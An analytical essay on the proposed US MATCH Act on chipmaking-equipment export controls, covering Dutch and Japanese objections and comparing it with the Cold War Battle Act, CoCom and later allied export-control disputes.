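Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced on 2 April 2026 that they would introduce the bill, and published a discussion draft. Representative Michael Baumgartner led the House version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved, according to 邵 (2026) in a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, *荷兰官员：反对美国立法加强半导体制造设备出口管制*. In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the bill was one of three on chip exports set to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation bill. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

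In late November the MATCH Act was still under negotiation, and Congress was discussing whether to attach it to the defence bill, according to Stan (2026) in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, which draws on Reuters. On 5 December the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that a final vote was expected before the holiday recess. Both articles still describe the 150-day deadline. The finer terms of the March draft, such as the waiver and the reach of the plant list, could differ in any text Congress adopts.

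The sponsors mainly argue that American controls are stricter than allied ones, so allied companies fill orders that American companies have to refuse, and China gets its equipment anyway. In his announcement, Ricketts also cites Chinese chipmakers' use of front companies and subsidiaries to get around controls aimed at named firms. Under a countrywide ban, the buyer's identity would matter much less. Several of the bill's supporters want the United States to try diplomacy first and impose its own controls on foreign machines only if that fails, and the sponsors present the deadline as leverage for those talks.

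*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment sold China about $38 billion of it in 2024, about 39 percent of their total sales. It also found that differences between American, Dutch and Japanese rules had let foreign firms supply Chinese companies that American firms could not. But three of the five companies are American, so the controls had not driven American firms out of the Chinese market.

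The argument about lost orders is also stronger for some machines than for others. Tokyo Electron can take an etching order from Lam Research, but no American company makes lithography machines comparable to ASML's, so ASML has no American rival to take orders from. ASML's sales to China rose steeply, from about 14 percent of its revenue in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024, but the case for stopping them has to rest on what the machines let China make.

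### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government lobbied against the bill for months before the dispute became prominent. In June, ministers were in Washington over it for the second time in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). On 18 November, Stanciuc reported that the government had told POLITICO the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

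Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma set out the objections in parliament on 26 November, beginning with sovereignty. He said the Netherlands would make its own export decisions. He did not argue that ASML should be free to sell whatever it wants to China, and the government already controls exports of many of its machines. On 4 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill unnecessary because rules and agreements were already in place, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). The bill's sponsors consider those rules too weak.

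The second objection is financial. 葉 reports that ASML gets about 20 percent of its revenue from China, and cites a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a higher figure, with up to $9 billion of sales at risk. In *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, Quell (2026) reports Sjoerdsma's warning that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The March draft would not go quite that far, because ASML could still supply existing foreign-owned plants there and sell equipment outside the covered categories to unlisted Chinese plants. But the ban on immersion machines and servicing would remove much of its most valuable Chinese business.

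Dutch politicians have also presented the bill as a European problem. Sjoerdsma told parliament that other countries' chip industries would suffer and that Europe must not fall behind in semiconductors. The lower house argued that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). That could happen if ASML had less money for research while Chinese toolmakers gained the customers it lost. The drafters tried to limit this risk by covering only equipment that China cannot yet match and by cutting Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts. Whether that would work depends on how quickly those companies could replace the parts.

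The government's immediate aim was to have the bill removed from the defence legislation. Sjoerdsma told parliament that this link had made the bill much more likely to pass soon, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Its account of the debate otherwise matches the Dutch and Reuters reporting. Ten lawmakers then proposed a motion asking the government to urge the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions. On 30 November the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation rather than have them imposed.

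Jetten criticised the bill again in Paris on 2 December, beside President Emmanuel Macron, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). The lower house wrote directly to Congress, an unusual step for a parliament, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). Jetten said on 4 December that the cabinet would send a letter too.

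If Congress passes the bill anyway, Sjoerdsma intends to ask the Trump administration not to enforce it. The administration might consider the request. According to 葉, a senior European official said the White House had described the bill as Congress's own initiative, and the administration has itself loosened some controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China.

Under the March draft, a reluctant administration could not delay for long, because the waiver lasts 90 days at most. It would have more discretion in deciding whether an ally had met the draft's test. Officials could accept somewhat weaker Dutch rules as having "the same practical effect", and the draft adopts a provision of existing export law that shields such decisions from most court challenges. Congress could contest them through hearings or new legislation.

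### Japan's position

Japan has as much reason to worry as the Netherlands. The 150-day deadline would apply to it, and Tokyo Electron earned around two-fifths of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025. The draft would also cover all immersion machines, including Nikon's. But in November and December, coverage of Japan was mainly about its companies, while Dutch ministers and the European Commission argued publicly against the bill.

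Japan's earlier conduct suggests that it would rather settle the matter in private. It tightened its controls in 2023 after the talks in Washington, but insisted that the controls were not aimed at any particular country. The MATCH Act would make that position hard to keep, because a Japanese rule could pass the American test only if it shut China out in practice. Japan would then be more exposed to the retaliation that Chinese officials threatened in 2024.

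## How the Cold War record is used in the argument over chip controls

Writers on chip controls often look to the Cold War for guidance, but they usually discuss CoCom, where the allies agreed their embargo lists, and rarely mention the Battle Act. Gray is an exception, naming the Act by its formal title in one sentence about how Washington kept allies in the embargo on China, but does not recommend copying it. Gray argues that allies complied because they depended on the United States, and that this dependence has since weakened.

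Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, argues that CoCom's early lists mainly reflected American interests because the allies relied on the Marshall Plan and other American aid. Bown does not mention the Battle Act, and this explanation does not involve a threat written into law.

Supporters of the MATCH Act mostly argue from recent events. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), by two analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), claims "strong precedent" for the bill, but the precedent is American diplomacy with the Netherlands and Japan since 2018. Neither the House bill's findings nor the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control* (2026) mentions the Cold War. Legislators may have drawn the comparison with the Cold War in hearings or speeches, but it seems to appear rarely in print. ChinaTalk, the newsletter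 that published Gray's essay, describes the bill in *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* as Congress's first major attempt to write export controls into law. That may be true of chips, but Congress wrote controls on strategic goods into law in 1951.

None of these writers argues in full from the Battle Act to the MATCH Act. Anyone who did would need four premises:

1. Allies would not have matched American controls without pressure.
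2. A credible penalty changed what they did.
3. The United States has comparable leverage today.
4. The gain in security outweighs the harm to American alliances.

### The two laws compared

The table sets the Battle Act beside the MATCH Act as the U.S. House of Representatives published it in April 2026.

| | Battle Act | MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Loss of American military, economic and financial aid | American controls on the ally's own chipmaking equipment |
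| Who bears it | The ally's government and armed forces | Companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron |
| Deadline | None for adopting controls; a knowing shipment put aid at risk once an item had been on the list for 60 days | 150 days to match American controls |
| Waiver | The president could continue aid repeatedly, except after shipments of arms or atomic materials | One extension of up to 90 days |
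| Scope | Arms and many kinds of strategic goods going to the Soviet bloc from countries that received aid | Chipmaking equipment and servicing for China and four other named countries, from any allied supplier |
| Duration | No end date | Five years |

The Battle Act's penalty, ending aid, could keep goods from the Soviet bloc only by persuading an allied government to stop them. If Truman had ended aid to Denmark in July 1952, the Soviet Union would still have had its tanker. The MATCH Act's penalty is itself a control on the goods, so it could keep a machine out of China even if the Dutch government never gave way. That makes it easier to carry out than a threat to end aid, which mainly hurt an ally's defences.

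Even if the 1951 Battle Act were still in force, it would also give Washington little leverage over the countries that matter most for chips. Its penalty was the withdrawal of U.S. aid, and the Netherlands and Japan now receive nothing comparable to the aid of the early 1950s. Under section 301, the president was to invite countries that received no aid to cooperate. If the Dutch government declined and licensed the sale of an ASML immersion lithography machine to SMIC, the law would provide no further step. The same would be true of an etching machine from Tokyo Electron.

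In June, Baumgartner offered a softer version of the newer law as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. Congress, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would give allies 240 days, with one extension of up to 60, instead of the 150 days that 葉 reported in December. It would also accept a presumption against licences for the listed plants instead of a flat refusal. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would write to the heads of that ally's equipment companies to warn them of the penalties for breaking American rules.

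The June version would also let the departments certify allied compliance to Congress confidentially. Confidential certifications would lack the deterrent effect that the public Battle Act reports may have had, and they would make it easier for an administration to accept weak allied rules without an argument.

### Whether allies would have acted without pressure

The first premise is the best supported. Britain and France started in 1949 with a much shorter control list than the American one, and today's allies have also moved later and less far than Washington. The Foundation for American Innovation puts the gap between the American controls of October 2022 and the allied ones at nine to eleven months. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* attributes such differences partly to missing legal powers, but also to allies' willingness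 to act and their capacity to enforce. A former Biden administration official told the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno, for *Hard Then, Harder Now*, that the Dutch had agreed to limit exports only "under significant duress".

But persuading an ally to adopt controls does not necessarily require a penalty. CNAS describes a coordination problem in which even governments that share American concerns do not want to be the first to give up the Chinese market. They need some assurance that their competitors will stop selling at the same time. CoCom could provide this because its decisions applied to all members at once. American officials now negotiate with one government after another, and Lind and Mastanduno note that Chinese firms used the delays to stockpile lithography machines.

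Ramon Marks, in a Jamestown Foundation commentary, wants a new CoCom with effective enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno advise against one. They expect a formal body would make governments choose openly between Washington and Beijing, and that some, such as South Korea, might decline to join. The MATCH Act's common deadline would achieve some of the same coordination without a new organisation. Its supporters can reasonably argue that eight years of talks have left large gaps, and that an unenforced deadline would probably lead to more talks.

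### Whether penalties changed what allies did

The Battle Act is weak evidence that threatening allies gets them to adopt controls, since presidents excused the allies' shipments and historians still disagree about whether the threat mattered. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a statutory requirement would make escalation credible this time, and the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) expects a firm deadline to get allies to act. But the Battle Act was also a statutory requirement, and the administration accepted it because the president could grant unlimited exceptions for goods other than arms and atomic materials. The supporters' case is therefore stronger if it rests on the MATCH Act's single short waiver than on its being a statute.

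Two later disputes show what happens when the United States does punish allied companies. In 1981 a Soviet importer approached Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, for machines that could shape submarine propellers. CoCom rules prohibited the sale. Lind and Mastanduno write that Toshiba Machine had refused earlier requests but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, helped calibrate the machines. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes how the exporters got the machines past officials: Norway's trade ministry recorded its exports as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's recorded its exports as older models that CoCom did not control. The propellers made Soviet submarines quieter and harder for NATO to track.

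The sale became public in 1987. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Bown writes that the anger alone frightened Toshiba and the Norwegian government into commissioning independent investigations. Toshiba also dismissed executives and apologised in newspaper advertisements, although a Japanese court fined it only $15,000. Other allied governments investigated their own exporters and found more violations.

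Congress imposed its own penalties in 1988. It barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from selling in the United States for three years, and excluded them and the Toshiba parent company from government contracts for the same period, according to the Jamestown Foundation commentary. Galeev and Sastry write that Washington banned Toshiba's products altogether. Bown writes that Congress softened the sanctions because the American military used the companies' goods, including Kongsberg's missiles, which fits better with the narrower ban the Jamestown commentary describes.

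The Toshiba-Kongsberg case is good evidence that the prospect of losing the American market can make a company, and even a government, act quickly. But the two companies had broken rules that Japan and Norway had accepted, so neither government could complain that Washington had imposed them. The MATCH Act, by contrast, would penalise allied companies because their governments had declined to adopt a rule. Bown also sees a risk that harsh penalties might make an ally less willing to add new goods to a joint list. Nobody found out whether the 1988 law would have had that effect, because the Berlin Wall fell the next year.

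The other dispute more closely resembles the foreign direct product rule. Western European companies were supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline when Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981. The Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union, and in 1982 extended the sanctions to cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries and foreign firms using American technology under licence. Washington claimed authority over goods made in Europe because they relied on American technology, as it does with chipmaking equipment today.

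European governments told their companies to ignore the order and fulfil their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and usually a close ally of Reagan, complained of layoffs and said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." France's foreign minister accused the United States of economic warfare against its allies. Lind and Mastanduno report that the embargo left the Soviet Union almost unaffected. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982.

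The pipeline dispute is the most awkward precedent for the MATCH Act, because the United States carried out its threat and the allies still did not comply. Supporters could answer that the Dutch government would find it harder to defy Washington now. Every ASML machine needs a light source from the company's American subsidiary, and the Dutch government could not replace those light sources by ordering ASML to keep selling. ASML also complied with the American rules of October 2022. The dispute is a better guide to how European governments would react than to whether ASML's machines would reach China.

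### What could take the place of aid

Lind and Mastanduno argue that Washington could win its allies' cooperation more easily during the Cold War. CoCom's members belonged to military alliances directed against the Soviet Union, and trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10 percent of their total trade. China, by contrast, is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and more reason to want American protection, but also more trade to lose.

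China can also retaliate. It supplies most of the world's graphite, gallium, germanium and antimony, and has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to American controls. Lind and Mastanduno add that China has threatened to cut off South Korea's rare earths if Korean firms use them in equipment for American military contractors. An ally that gave up Soviet trade in 1951 lost coal or timber, but one that gives up chip sales to China today also has to consider what China might do to its carmakers and arms manufacturers.

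Tariffs are the most obvious substitute for aid, since a president can impose them and then offer to remove them. But according to 葉, Europe was already expecting new American tariffs for other reasons when Congress took up the bill. A government that expects tariffs whatever it does has less reason to make a concession to avoid them. The European Union also sets trade policy for all its members, so a tariff aimed at ASML's home country could start a dispute with the whole bloc.

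Threatening to withdraw military protection would repeat the Battle Act's main weakness on a larger scale, because the United States would damage an alliance it needs against China. Gray also thinks Washington has used up much of its credibility with threats over lesser matters, such as Greenland and Spain's refusal to let its bases be used for the war in Iran.

Access to American customers has a better record as leverage, given how quickly Toshiba responded. Access to American technology is stronger still, and the MATCH Act relies on it. CNAS calls this leverage enormous because American technology is used throughout the chip supply chain. Washington had no such leverage over the Danish shipyard in 1952. It probably has more power over allied equipment companies now than it had over European exporters then, but less over allied governments.

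Using that power could weaken it by encouraging foreign companies to replace American parts. When the United States restricted satellite technology, foreign manufacturers began to design American parts out of their products. American firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, according to Lind and Mastanduno. ASML could not replace its light sources quickly, but a law that threatened its largest business decisions every few years would give it a reason to start looking for alternatives.

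The United States could also reward allies for adopting controls, an approach the 1955 staff study recommended over pressure. The Senate's version of the MATCH Act calls a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives the best path to alignment. Bown suggests that new chip plants built with American, European and Japanese subsidies could be one such incentive, since they would buy equipment and make up for some of the lost Chinese orders. CNAS expects demand for AI chips to have a similar effect.

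### Whether the gain would justify the damage

Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom, "for all intents and purposes", worked. They argue that it kept the leading technological powers roughly aligned for 45 years and made computers hard for the Soviet Union to get. The Jamestown Foundation commentary goes further and ranks export controls with NATO among the main reasons the West prevailed.

Estimates of the effect on Soviet technology are less clear. Lind and Mastanduno cite Maurice Mountain, a former director of the Defense Department's export control work, who estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. These figures are hard to reconcile unless they measure different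 things. Both came from officials who wanted strict controls, and the department's large figure for the mid-1970s made the thefts look more damaging. The economist Philip Hanson more cautiously judged that the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military development.

CoCom aimed to limit what the Soviet Union gained from Western technology, and the Soviet economy's own problems did much to limit those gains. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all compete for the same IBM computer. Soviet factories also struggled to learn from the technology they obtained. The managers of one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction to open a valve to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times.

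Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from this history, all discouraging for chip controls:

- **Controls spread.** Officials meant CoCom's list to be selective, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 the United States pressed for stricter controls even on ordinary personal computers. American chip controls have already grown several times since 2022. A former Biden official described fighting every day to keep them narrow.
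- **The target gets much of the technology anyway.** By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal it, and CoCom members were granting thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s. China also smuggles and steals, and its companies are much better at building on what they acquire.
- **Enforcement divides allies.** The pipeline dispute is their main example, and they expect Washington to turn to extraterritorial controls again as frustration grows.

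The second lesson applies less well to lithography than to chips. Smugglers can carry chips in a shoebox, but an immersion lithography machine is enormous and needs regular servicing by its maker. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, claims that ending this servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. If so, the benefit would be much larger than anything the Battle Act achieved. But the claim depends on Chinese engineers being unable to learn to maintain the machines themselves, and Huawei has hired former employees of ASML and other toolmakers for a research centre with about 30,000 staff.

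Lind and Mastanduno suspect that controls may speed up Chinese innovation by making it necessary. CNAS replies that foreign sales and servicing already help Chinese engineers build their own tools. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger. The Foundation for American Innovation expects Huawei's 2026 output of its newest AI chip to be less than 1 percent of American-designed production, after adjusting for quality, which is some evidence that limited access to equipment still holds China back. That supports keeping controls on equipment, but it does not show how much the MATCH Act would add.

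The damage to alliances is just as uncertain. CNAS accepts that it would be real but argues that relations have survived bigger shocks and that one more is unlikely to break them, although shocks can accumulate. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, criticised unilateral measures with extraterritorial effects while visiting Beijing, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the idea that Washington can align allied controls in this way politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous.

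CNAS, which backs the bill, concedes that allies have a fair complaint, because Washington wants their companies to give up Chinese revenue while American firms may still sell China some advanced chips. The Trump administration restricted one of Nvidia's chips in April 2025 and allowed its sale again by August, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. Truman did not have this problem in 1951, because the United States was already withholding more kinds of goods from the Soviet bloc than it asked its allies to withhold.
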